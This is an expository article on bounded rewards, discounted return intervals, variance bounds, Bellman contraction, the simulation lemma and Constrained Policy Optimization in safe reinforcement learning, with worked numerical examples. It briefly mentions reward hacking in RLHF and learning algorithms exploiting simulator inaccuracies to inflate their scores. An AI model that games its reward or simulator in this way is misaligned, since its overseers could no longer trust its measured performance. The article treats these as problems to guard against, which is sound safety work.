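# Bounded rewards, bounded discounted returns and their role in safe reinforcement learning

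## What are rewards, discounted returns and bounded rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Engineers have trained robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also avoid certain outcomes, such as a collision or a fall, either while they learn or once they are in use.

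Much of the theory depends on the assumption that every reward lies between two known numbers. If later rewards are also discounted, so that they count for less than earlier ones, the agent's total reward lies between two known numbers too. Researchers use this fact to compare ways of behaving, to choose how heavily to penalise a failure, and to set limits on cost.

### States, actions and policies

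The standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action), a reward, and a discount factor. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, and it multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

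For example, a walking robot's state is the position and velocity of every joint, and its actions are the forces its motors apply. The transitions follow the laws of physics, with some randomness because floors can be slippery. At each time step, the robot receives a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the robot walks at the target speed, decreases as its speed drifts from the target, and is 0 if it stands still. The discount factor is 0.99. The robot can also fall, which breaks it.

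Rewards in *dm_control* (2020), a software package of simulated-robot tasks, also lie between 0 and 1 by design. A helper function returns 1 while some quantity, such as speed, is inside its target range, and can be set to decline smoothly outside it. Designers combine several such scores by averaging or multiplying them, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. The only exception in the package's benchmark suite is a classic linear control problem.

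A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either a fixed action or a set of probabilities over actions. Running the policy once produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Another run from the same starting state may produce a different trajectory, because the transitions are random and the policy may be too.

### Return and value

The discounted return adds up the rewards along one trajectory, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ to the power t:

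G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the robot receives rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and 1 over four steps and then breaks. At γ = 0.99 its return is 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.9801 × 0 + 0.9703 × 1, or about 2.465, just under the undiscounted sum of 2.5. At γ = 0.5 the return is 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.125 = 1.375, with the last step adding only 0.125.

The return can also be computed backwards from the last step, because the return from any step equals the reward on that step plus γ times the return from the next one. With γ = 0.99, this gives 1, then 0.99, then 1.4801, then 2.465 again. Many learning algorithms depend on this relation because it lets them improve an estimate for one state from an estimate for the next without waiting for the trajectory to finish.

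A return belongs to a single trajectory. Value is the expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories a policy might produce from a given state, weighted by their probabilities. It is usually written V, or Q when the first action is also fixed. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a ramp, and its current policy gives it an 80% chance of getting down safely and earning 1 on every step, and a 20% chance of falling at once and earning nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, the safe descent has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the fall has a return of 0. The value is therefore 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. Neither trajectory has a return of 80, and a designer who sees only the value cannot tell this policy from one that never falls and earns 0.8 on every step.

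### Discounting and the effective horizon

One reason to discount is that some tasks have no natural end. Without discounting, a robot that earns 1 on every step forever and a robot that earns 0.5 both have infinite totals, so we can't use the totals to rank them.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives two further justifications for discounting. The economic one is that a reward received sooner is worth more if the recipient can invest it. The other treats γ as the probability that the process continues after each step, as it might for a robot that can break down. The chance that it is still running at step t is then γ to the power t, which is the weight that discounting gives to that step. For the walking robot, this would mean a 1% chance of stopping after each step and an average life of 100 steps. This chance of stopping is the same whatever the robot does, but a real robot's chance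 of falling depends on how it walks, so a designer cannot represent the risk of falling by lowering γ.

The 100 steps are the robot's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter to a discounting agent. The first 100 steps carry only about 63% of the total weight. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* also gives a half-weight horizon, which is 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead counts the steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight, and the robot needs 459 steps to cover all but 1%. Rewards beyond any of these horizons still carry some weight.

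The horizon is also measured in steps, not seconds. If the robot chooses an action fifty times a second, 100 steps last two seconds, and a reward or penalty ten seconds away has a weight of about 0.007. Doubling the control rate at the same γ would halve the horizon in seconds. *dm_control* handles this by computing γ from the step length and a time constant in seconds. By that formula, a designer who halves the step length must raise γ from 0.99 to about 0.995 to keep the same horizon in seconds.

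Discounting can also change which policy is best. Practitioners often train on discounted reward and then judge the result by total reward. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the two conflict. An agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from a first state to a second. From there it can go back for a reward of γ, or leave for good for a reward of −1. At γ = 0.99, circling forever has a discounted value of −1 and leaving has a value of −1.99, so circling is better under the discounted objective. Without discounting, leaving gives a total reward of −2, while circling loses 0.01 every round, so its total reaches −2 after 200 rounds and keeps falling. Moving γ closer to 1 does not remove the conflict, because the reward for going back equals γ.

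### Terminal states

A terminal state is one that the process never leaves. The agent conventionally earns no reward after reaching one (Szepesvári, 2009, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for MDPs*). For the walking robot, "broken" is a terminal state, so every later term in its return is zero.

How much this convention discourages a fall depends on where zero sits in the range of rewards. The robot's rewards run from 0 to 1, so receiving zero for ever is its worst possible future, and breaking loses it any reward it would have earned. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the range becomes −1 to 0. Its length is unchanged, but zero for ever is now the best possible future, and a robot that cannot walk perfectly does better by falling over at once. Yin and colleagues let the designer choose the terminal state's value. In their example, setting it to 2/γ instead of zero makes leaving the best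 policy by both measures.

The *dm_control* benchmark suite stops each evaluation at a time limit of 1,000 steps, but its tasks, except the linear control problem, have no terminal states. The agent should therefore treat the task as if it could have continued past the limit. The suite's scores are undiscounted sums of rewards, with a maximum of 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return of a perfect run is just under 100, so the scores are not comparable with discounted returns.

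### Reward and cost

A cost is a number that measures harm or expense, and a good policy keeps it low. Designers can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, so that the agent weighs harm, such as a fall, against the rewards it could get. Alternatively, they can add up the cost separately and allow only policies whose expected total cost stays below a set limit, called the cost threshold.

Including a cost in the reward changes the reward's range. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* subtracts the cost of each action from the reward within the discounted sum. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026), a robotics paper, takes Control Suite tasks with rewards between 0 and 1 and penalises large actions by adding a term equal to minus the sum of their absolute values. With two motors, each taking a setting between −1 and 1, that term ranges from −2 to 0. Adding it at full weight would widen the reward's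 range from [0, 1] to [−2, 1]. The size of penalty needed to deter a failure is calculated separately, starting from this range.

### What "bounded" can mean

A reward is bounded if it always lies within a fixed finite interval, whatever the state, the action or the noise. Szepesvári includes this in the definition of the decision process by requiring every reward the agent might draw to lie between −R and R for some fixed number R. The walking robot's reward is bounded because its formula only produces values from 0 to 1.

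A weaker assumption bounds only the expected reward in each state, not individual rewards. Suppose the robot's reward came from a speed sensor with normally distributed noise. The average reading in every state might lie between 0 and 1, while single readings could be 1.3 or −0.4, and very occasionally much further outside that range. The value would still have known bounds; the proof in a problem set from Stanford's *CS234* (2022) requires only a cap on the reward assigned to each state and action. But the return of a single trajectory could fall outside those bounds, which matters when estimating value by averaging returns.

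*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (Maity and Mitra, 2024) first assumes that every noisy reward stays within a fixed range, then drops that assumption and limits only the means and the variance. It warns against confusing the two assumptions and adds that without limits on the means, even the values are not guaranteed to be finite. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) also keeps the mean reward between r_min and r_max but puts no limit on single rewards. A distribution is "heavy-tailed" if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the tails are heavy enough, the infinite sum that defines the return may not converge (*On solutions of the distributional Bellman equation*, 2022).

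Another option is to bound the discounted sum directly. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) notes that earlier work typically assumed each reward to lie in a known range, by convention 0 to 1, and requires only that the discounted sum lie in a known interval. If a robot earns a single reward of 50 for finishing a delivery and nothing otherwise, that reward falls outside the 0-to-1 range, but the robot's return never exceeds 50.

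The weakest claim is that all the rewards seen so far fell within some range, which puts no limit on the next reward. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), a paper on estimating a system's behaviour from repeated simulation, shows how this can mislead. In one example, a large reward turns up in about one run in a thousand and accounts for the entire average of 1. The experiment repeatedly drew 500 runs and computed a textbook 95% confidence interval, which contained the true average only about 39% of the time. This is because 500 runs miss a one-in-a-thousand event with probability 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%, and the interval computed from such a sample runs from zero to zero.

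In safety work, a rare event is more likely to be a loss than a gain. If a robot falls in one run in a thousand, there is about a 61% chance that 500 runs will contain no fall. Collecting more runs makes a miss less likely, but the observed range is still not a bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents the classical Bahadur–Savage theorem, by which no method can produce finite confidence intervals for the mean of a quantity with no known limits that are valid for every possible distribution, however much data the method uses. The limits have to come from outside the data, for instance from the formula that computes the reward.

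## How does a bound on each reward give a bound on the return?

A discounted return is a weighted sum of rewards, and the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on have a finite total. If no reward exceeds r_max, the return cannot exceed r_max times that total. The same reasoning with r_min gives a lower bound.

### The sum of the weights

Let S be the sum of the first T weights:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)

Multiply both sides by γ:

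γS = γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) + γ^T

Subtract the second line from the first. Everything cancels except the 1 and the γ^T:

(1 − γ)S = 1 − γ^T

Since γ is less than 1, we can divide by 1 − γ:

S = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

As T grows, γ^T shrinks towards 0, so the infinitely many weights add up to 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the total is 100, which is also the effective horizon.

### The return interval

Every reward satisfies r_min ≤ r_t ≤ r_max. Multiplying by γ^t, which is never negative, preserves both inequalities, and adding up over all steps gives

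r_min/(1 − γ) ≤ G ≤ r_max/(1 − γ)

The derivation does not depend on the transitions or the policy, so the interval holds for every trajectory, even if the policy acts at random or uses the whole history. V and Q are averages of returns, so they lie in the same interval. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) and *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) both take rewards between 0 and 1 and state the result as 0 ≤ V ≤ 1/(1 − γ).

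Returns can reach both ends of the interval. At γ = 0.99, a robot that earns 1 on every step forever has a return of exactly 100, and one that stands still forever has a return of 0. In the example by Yin and colleagues, an agent that stays in the first state forever receives −1 on every step, so its return is −1/(1 − γ), the lowest possible when no reward is below −1. Someone who knows only r_min, r_max and γ therefore cannot narrow the interval.

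In a particular task, the true range of returns may be much narrower than the formula's range. The delivery robot that earns a single reward of 50 has rewards between 0 and 50, so the formula gives an upper bound of 5,000 on its return, a hundred times the most it can collect.

If a task can end, r_min and r_max must also account for the zero rewards after it ends. Suppose a robot receives between 0.5 and 1 on every step until it breaks. Using r_min = 0.5 would give a lower limit of 50 on the return, but a robot that breaks after one step may have a return of only 0.5, so the correct r_min is 0. Yin and colleagues replace the zeros with a constant reward of (1 − γ)C in the terminal state, which gives that state a value of exactly C. The interval then holds without changing r_min, provided (1 − γ)C lies between r_min and r_max.

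Some authors bound only the size of the reward. In *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang (2026) assumes that every reward lies between −R and R and concludes that every value lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ). For rewards between 0 and 1 at γ = 0.99, this gives a range of −100 to 100, which is twice as wide as necessary because the values can't be negative.

The table gives the return interval for three reward ranges. The last row is for the walking task with the penalty for large actions on two motors.

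| Rewards | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 1,000 |
| −1 to 1 | −10 to 10 | −100 to 100 | −1,000 to 1,000 |
| −2 to 1 | −20 to 10 | −200 to 100 | −2,000 to 1,000 |

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the agent look ten times further ahead, and it also makes the interval ten times longer.

If a task always lasts exactly H steps, the return is a finite sum and lies between r_min(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) and r_max(1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ). Without discounting, the bounds are H × r_min and H × r_max. For a 1,000-step episode with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.999, the highest possible return is about 632, compared with the infinite-horizon bound of 1,000.

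### Ignoring everything after T steps

No one can run a simulation forever, so it is useful to know how much of the return lies beyond a given step. The part of the return after the first T steps is

γ^T (r_T + γr_(T+1) + γ²r_(T+2) + …)

The bracket is itself a discounted return. If R is the largest absolute reward, the bracket is at most R/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the ignored part is at most

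γ^T R/(1 − γ)

To keep this below an error ε, T must satisfy

T ≥ ln(R/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

If γ = 0.99 and rewards are up to 1, the part of the return ignored after T steps is at most 100 × 0.99^T. To keep the error within 0.1, 0.99^T must be at most 0.001. Dividing ln(1000) = 6.908 by ln(1/0.99) = 0.01005 gives 687.3, so T = 688 is enough. The same accuracy takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9 and 9,206 at γ = 0.999. By comparison, each tenfold reduction in the error at γ = 0.99 adds only about 229 steps.

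*Introductions*, a set of University of Alberta course notes, derives this bound for rewards between 0 and 1. The notes call this number of steps, rather than 1/(1 − γ), the "effective horizon". They also give a simpler formula that replaces ln(1/γ) with 1 − γ. This formula never gives too few steps, and in the example it gives 691 instead of 688.

*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the bound to correct for artificial time limits. If a simulator stops a robot after 1,000 steps, a return computed from one of the last steps omits most of the reward the robot would have earned later. The paper extends the simulation until the omitted part is below a chosen tolerance. At γ = 0.99, with rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the new limit would be 1,688 steps. The paper's formula uses the largest reward, but if penalties are larger in size than any reward,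 it needs the largest absolute value instead.

Bounding the return directly can give a shorter cut-off than bounding each reward. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* assumes that the discounted sum from every state lies between 0 and some V_max, so the rewards after T steps contribute at most γ^T V_max. For the delivery robot, V_max is 50, and keeping the error within 0.1 at γ = 0.99 takes 619 steps. The same calculation takes 1,077 steps if it uses only the bound on each reward, which is also 50.

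The truncation bound also limits how much a late failure can change the return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, two trajectories that agree for the first 688 steps have returns within 0.1 of each other, even if one robot then breaks and the other walks on forever. At fifty actions a second, 688 steps last about 14 seconds. To give later falls more weight, the designer must raise γ or add a penalty, and a large penalty increases the reward bound R.

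### Rescaling and shifting rewards

Suppose a designer replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is positive. If episodes never end, every return G becomes

aG + b/(1 − γ)

Multiplying each reward by a multiplies the interval's length by a, and adding b moves the interval without changing its length. All returns change by the same rule, so all values do too, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds only if b is added on every step of every trajectory. If a robot breaks early and its trajectory ends, most of the shift is never added to its return.

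Choosing a = 1/(r_max − r_min) and b = −r_min/(r_max − r_min) puts all rewards between 0 and 1. For the walking task with rewards from −2 to 1, the new reward is (r + 2)/3. Returns between −200 and 100 become returns between 0 and 100, and a value of 40 becomes 80. The Stanford problem set instead multiplies rewards between 0 and R_max by (1 − γ)/R_max, which puts the values themselves between 0 and 1.

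Chen and colleagues say that rewards can be normalised to the range 0 to 1 without loss of generality. This is correct for the choice of policy, but normalising also rescales errors. In the walking task, an error of 0.1 in the normalised value is an error of 0.3 in the original units, so a designer who needs a certain accuracy in the original units must first convert it to the normalised scale.

A shift may also depend on the state. The Stanford problem set covers potential-based reward shaping, which adds a bonus of γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where φ is any function of the state. Designers use these bonuses to give the agent earlier feedback. In the discounted sum of bonuses along a trajectory, each γφ(s′) cancels the −φ(s′) of the next step. If φ is bounded, only −φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. The bonuses therefore change the return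 by an amount that doesn't depend on the agent's actions, so the best policy stays the same.

The formula can give a return interval that is far too wide. Suppose the original rewards lie between 0 and 1, the shaping potential φ lies between 0 and 10, and γ = 0.99. Single shaped rewards can then be anywhere from −10 to 10.9, so the formula gives a return interval from −1,000 to 1,090. The actual returns lie between −10 and 100. The formula's interval is wider because it uses only the range of single rewards and doesn't account for the way a large bonus on one step must be offset later.

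### How much can the return vary?

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A quantity confined to an interval of length L has a variance of at most L²/4 (Popoviciu's inequality). Every point in the interval is within L/2 of the midpoint, so the quantity's average squared distance from the midpoint is at most L²/4. The variance can't be larger than this, because the average squared distance from a fixed point is smallest when that point is the mean.

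The return interval has length (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), so

Var(G) ≤ (r_max − r_min)² / (4(1 − γ)²)

For the walking robot at γ = 0.99, the variance of the return is at most 100²/4 = 2,500, so the standard deviation is at most 50. The variance reaches this limit when the return is equally likely to be 0 or 100. On the ramp, where the robot has an 80% chance of a return of 100 and a 20% chance of 0, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 × 100² = 1,600.

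In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply the inequality to training language models. They show that if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². (Their appendix misprints Popoviciu's inequality, but the calculation that follows is correct.) They argue that large rewards make the return too variable for the critic, the network that learns to predict it. Their training curves show a steadier critic when the main reward is bounded.

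Their theorem only weakly explains this result, because at γ = 0.99 it allows a variance of 10,000. But in their set-up the main reward arrives once, at the end of a response, and lies between 0 and 1, so it contributes at most 1/4 to the variance. The rest comes from a penalty on every token (a word or piece of a word), which grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. This penalty has no fixed limit, and the theorem assumes that the designer has given it a small enough weight.

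*Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) limits the variance to 1/(1 − γ)², which for rewards between 0 and 1 is four times the quarter-span bound. *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012) calculates the variance more closely, using a recursion. The variance from the present state and action is the variance due to uncertainty about the next state, plus γ² times the average variance from that next state. A policy whose next states all have similar values therefore has a low variance, however wide the return interval is.

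*Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) makes this precise for the optimal policy. It bounds the variance of the return by 5H/(1 − γ) when γ is at least 1 − 1/H, where H measures how much total reward the agent loses by starting in a bad state instead of a good one. With H = 10 and γ = 0.999, the variance is at most 50,000, compared with 250,000 from the quarter-span bound. At γ = 0.99, the new bound is 5,000, which is worse than the quarter-span bound of 2,500. The improvement also depends on the agent being able to recover from bad states. When a fall is permanent, as on the ramp, the variance can come close to the quarter-span bound.

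### Adding an entropy bonus

Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, so that it keeps trying different actions. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the regularised value by adding −λ log π(a|s) to the reward on every step, where λ sets the size of the bonus.

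With n available actions, entropy lies between 0, when the policy always picks the same action, and log n, when all actions are equally likely. The average bonus per step is therefore between 0 and λ log n, and

r_min/(1 − γ) ≤ V ≤ (r_max + λ log n)/(1 − γ)

With four actions, λ = 0.1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bonus is at most 0.1 × log 4 = 0.139 per step, which raises the upper limit from 100 to about 113.9. The limit for Q is slightly lower, at about 113.7, because the first action is already fixed and earns no bonus. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the limit for Q as (1 + γλ log n)/(1 − γ) for n actions.

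These limits apply to values, which are averages, so a single trajectory can exceed them. An action with a probability of one in a million earns a bonus of 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38 when it occurs, ten times the largest possible average bonus, and rarer actions earn more. The limits also require a finite number of actions. If a motor can take any setting in a continuous range, the corresponding entropy can be negative without limit, and the values then have no lower bound.

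### The Bellman operator

The return interval limits the values but does not say what they are. To compute them, algorithms use the relation between the return from one step and the return from the next. Start with any guess V of how much each state is worth. The Bellman operator, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, turns it into a new guess TV:

(TV)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × the average of V(s′) over next states s′ ]

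Value iteration applies the operator repeatedly. Suppose an upright robot can walk fast, for a reward of 1 and a 2% chance of breaking on each step, or walk slowly, for a reward of 0.6 and no risk. The broken state has value 0, and γ = 0.99. Starting from a guess of 0, the first update gives the upright state a value of 1, the reward for walking fast. The second update compares 1 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 1 = 1.9702 for walking fast with 0.6 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.59 for walking slowly, and keeps the larger value, 1.9702. Walking fast remains the better choice for the first 31 updates. After those updates, the guess is above 20.2, the point at which the expected loss from breaking equals the extra reward, so walking slowly is better from the 32nd update on. The guesses approach 60, the value of walking slowly forever, while the value of walking fast forever is only about 33.6.

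If the first guess is 0, the guess after k updates is the best possible value over k steps. A robot that planned only 31 steps ahead would therefore choose the risky gait.

The four-step proof that value iteration always works defines the distance between two guesses V and W as their largest difference in any state, written ‖V − W‖.

First, the operator turns a bounded guess into another bounded guess. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, no new value exceeds R + γ‖V‖. This step requires bounded rewards. Zhang adds that if the old guess is within R/(1 − γ), so is the new one, because R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ).

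Second, the operator brings any two guesses closer together. For a fixed state and action, the reward is the same in TV and TW, so it cancels. What is left is γ times an average of V − W over next states, which is at most γ‖V − W‖. Agarwal and colleagues deal with the maximum by noting that the best of several numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any of them. Therefore

‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖

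Because γ is less than 1, each application of T shrinks the distance, which is why T is called a contraction. This step does not depend on the size of the rewards.

Third, the guesses converge to a single limit. Each update changes the guess by at most γ times as much as the previous update did. By the geometric series, the remaining changes therefore have a finite total that shrinks towards zero as the updates continue, so the guesses settle on a bounded function that T leaves unchanged. This function is unique, because if T left both V and W unchanged, the distance between them would be at most γ times itself, which for γ below 1 is possible only if the distance is zero.

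Fourth, the limit V is the optimal value. If we apply V = TV n times, V equals the expected discounted reward over n steps under the best choices, plus γ^n times the average value of the state reached. The last term goes to zero as n grows, because V is bounded and γ is less than 1. The same argument without the maximum gives the value of any fixed policy.

If γ = 1, the second and third steps fail. With a single state and a reward of 1, the update is V → V + 1, so V grows without limit. If the reward is 0 instead, the update is V → V, and every number is a solution.

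The first step fails when rewards are unbounded. Suppose a machine passes through states 1, 2, 3 and so on, and receives a reward of n in state n. At γ = 0.99 every state has a finite value, but the values increase without limit, so the value function is unbounded. A weighted measure of distance can sometimes repair the proof. If there are finitely many states and actions, and each state-action pair has one fixed reward, the rewards are always bounded.

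The proof also covers the entropy bonus. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the operator with the bonus is a contraction on bounded functions if rewards are bounded and γ is less than 1. *A Regularized Approach to Sparse Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) shows that applying this operator once gives a value at most λ log n higher than applying the operator without the bonus, where log n is the largest possible entropy with n actions. Over all steps, the bonus therefore raises the optimal value by at most λ log n/(1 − γ), or 13.9 in the four-action example.

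The contraction also limits how many updates are needed. After k updates, the error is at most γ^k times the error of the first guess. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the first guess is 0, the return interval limits that first error to at most 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this limit is 100, and 688 updates reduce an error of that size to less than 0.1, as in the truncation example. The number of updates does not depend on the number of states, although each update takes longer when there are more states.

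A small error in a value estimate can cause a larger loss in the value of the policy based on it. Agarwal and colleagues show that if an estimate of Q is wrong by at most ε, a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate can fall short of the best value by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 in Q could lower the policy's value by up to 20, out of a maximum of 100. Their theorem requires 1,221 updates to guarantee a policy within 0.1 of the best. The two-gait robot needs far fewer because its estimate only has to rank two actions correctly.

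## Why are bounded returns needed to tell whether one policy is better than another?

Without discounting, a policy that earns 1 on every step forever and a policy that earns 2 both have infinite returns. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, their returns are 100 and 200. Average reward per step would also distinguish them, but it ignores anything that happens in a finite stretch of time, however bad.

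Two policies with finite values can be ranked by comparing those values, but in practice engineers have to estimate them from an imperfect simulator, data from an earlier policy, or a limited number of runs. The ranking is reliable only if the estimation errors are small compared with the difference between the two values, and the range of possible returns limits how large those errors can be. In the examples below, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99 unless stated otherwise, so returns lie between 0 and 100.

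### Testing policies in an imperfect simulator

Suppose a simulator has the right rewards but slightly wrong transition probabilities. A policy has value V in the real world and V̂ in the simulator. Let ε be the largest total-variation distance, over all states, between the real and simulated distributions of the next state. Total-variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

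Each value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel, which leaves

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ × [real average of V(s′) − simulated average of V̂(s′)]

Adding and subtracting the simulated average of V(s′) splits this into two parts:

γ × [real average of V(s′) − simulated average of V(s′)] + γ × [simulated average of V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part compares averages of the same function under two distributions. Moving a share ε of the probability changes an average by at most ε times the length of the interval containing V, which is L/(1 − γ) for rewards of span L. The second part is at most γ times the largest error in any state, ‖V − V̂‖. Therefore

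‖V − V̂‖ ≤ γεL/(1 − γ) + γ‖V − V̂‖

and, solving for the error,

‖V − V̂‖ ≤ γεL/(1 − γ)²

This result is called the simulation lemma. The first part of its proof requires V to be bounded, because otherwise moving even a tiny share of probability could change V's average by any amount.

With ε = 0.01, the lemma's error bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing about a policy's value when the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability on each step. Errors in the reward matter much less, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, because they are multiplied by 1/(1 − γ) only once. A reward that is wrong by 0.01 on every step changes the value by at most 1.

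Part of the problem is the lemma itself. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability on every step without end, so after 100 steps it has misplaced all of it, and later still more than all. They track instead the overlap between the real and simulated distributions of states. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, so after 100 steps at least 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, remains. Adding up the discounted consequences gives, for correct rewards between 0 and 1,

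‖V − V̂‖ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

At ε = 0.01, the limit is 49.7. No smaller limit is possible, because the values in two simple worlds can differ by this much. In the real world, a robot receives a reward of 1 on every step forever, for a value of 100. In the simulated world, it has a 1% chance on each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward, so its value is 50.3. This false risk has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9801.

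| Simulator error ε | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

The two bounds are nearly equal for small errors, where the old lemma's bound is the best linear approximation to the new one. The old bound is vacuous for large errors because it exceeds 100.

Errors of this size can reverse the ranking of two policies. The two-gait robot from the previous section can walk slowly, for a value of 60, or walk fast with a 2% chance of breaking on each step, for a value of 33.6. If a simulator uses a 0.5% chance of breaking, an error of only 1.5 percentage points in the transition probabilities, the simulated value of walking fast is 66.9 and the engineer picks the wrong gait. The same happens with any simulated chance of breaking below about 0.67%.

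An engineer who compares two policies in the same simulator must allow for an error in each. Lobel and Parr show that the policy that looks best in the simulator can fall short of the truly best one by up to twice the error for a single policy. At ε = 0.01, this shortfall can be as large as 99.5 out of 100. A simulated gap of 10 is conclusive only if each value is accurate to within 5, which requires ε below about 0.00053.

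Searching for the best policy makes these errors more likely to matter. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that a learning algorithm will find and exploit small inaccuracies that raise its simulated score. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They train the simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy whose real and simulated values differ most. In their control experiments, this cut the prediction error in the regions that mattered to the policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Their guarantee averages the simulator's error over the states a policy visits, which is easier to satisfy than a limit on every state. It contains a factor of (1 − γ) to the power −3/2, with the error measured as a discounted sum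 over the whole trajectory. Converting that sum to an average per step gives the same (1 − γ)⁻² factor as the lemma.

### Comparing a policy with its update

Many algorithms change a policy in small steps, using data from the current policy to choose the next one. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit how much a step can lower the reward or raise the cost. Let J_C(π) be the expected discounted cost of the old policy π, and J_C(π′) that of the new policy π′. Their bound is

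J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + 2γε_C E[D(s)]/(1 − γ)²

The terms are as follows.

- A_C(s, a) is the advantage of an action, measured in cost. It is the change in expected future cost if the agent takes action a in state s and then goes back to the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The average is over the states the old policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions the new policy would take there.
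- D(s) is the total-variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s, averaged over the same states.
- ε_C is the largest average advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

The first term would equal the change in cost exactly if its average used the states that the *new* policy visits, but the engineer has no data on those states before running that policy. The second term bounds the resulting error. One of its factors of 1/(1 − γ) turns an average per step into a total, and the other accounts for how a small change in actions affects the states the agent visits on all later steps. Bounded costs keep ε_C finite because no advantage can exceed the length of the interval of possible discounted costs. The same bound with the signs reversed limits how much reward an update can lose.

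The resulting algorithm, also called Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, looks for the update with the highest estimated reward whose estimated cost, using only the first term, stays within the cost threshold d. It also requires the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies, another measure of how much two distributions differ, to be at most δ. Pinsker's inequality says that the total-variation distance is at most the square root of half this divergence. Substituting it into the bound gives a guarantee for each update:

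J_C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε_C/(1 − γ)²

In their experiments, Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, so the last term is about 5,629 × ε_C. One task rewards a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle and assigns a cost of 1 to each step outside a safe strip, with a threshold of 10. The cost per step is at most 1, so the discounted cost can't exceed 200. But if ε_C is 0.1, the guarantee only limits the cost after an update to 573. The bound exceeds 200, and so rules nothing out, once ε_C passes 0.034. An ε_C of 0.034 means that in some state, the new policy's actions change the expected future cost by about a thirtieth of the cost of one unsafe step.

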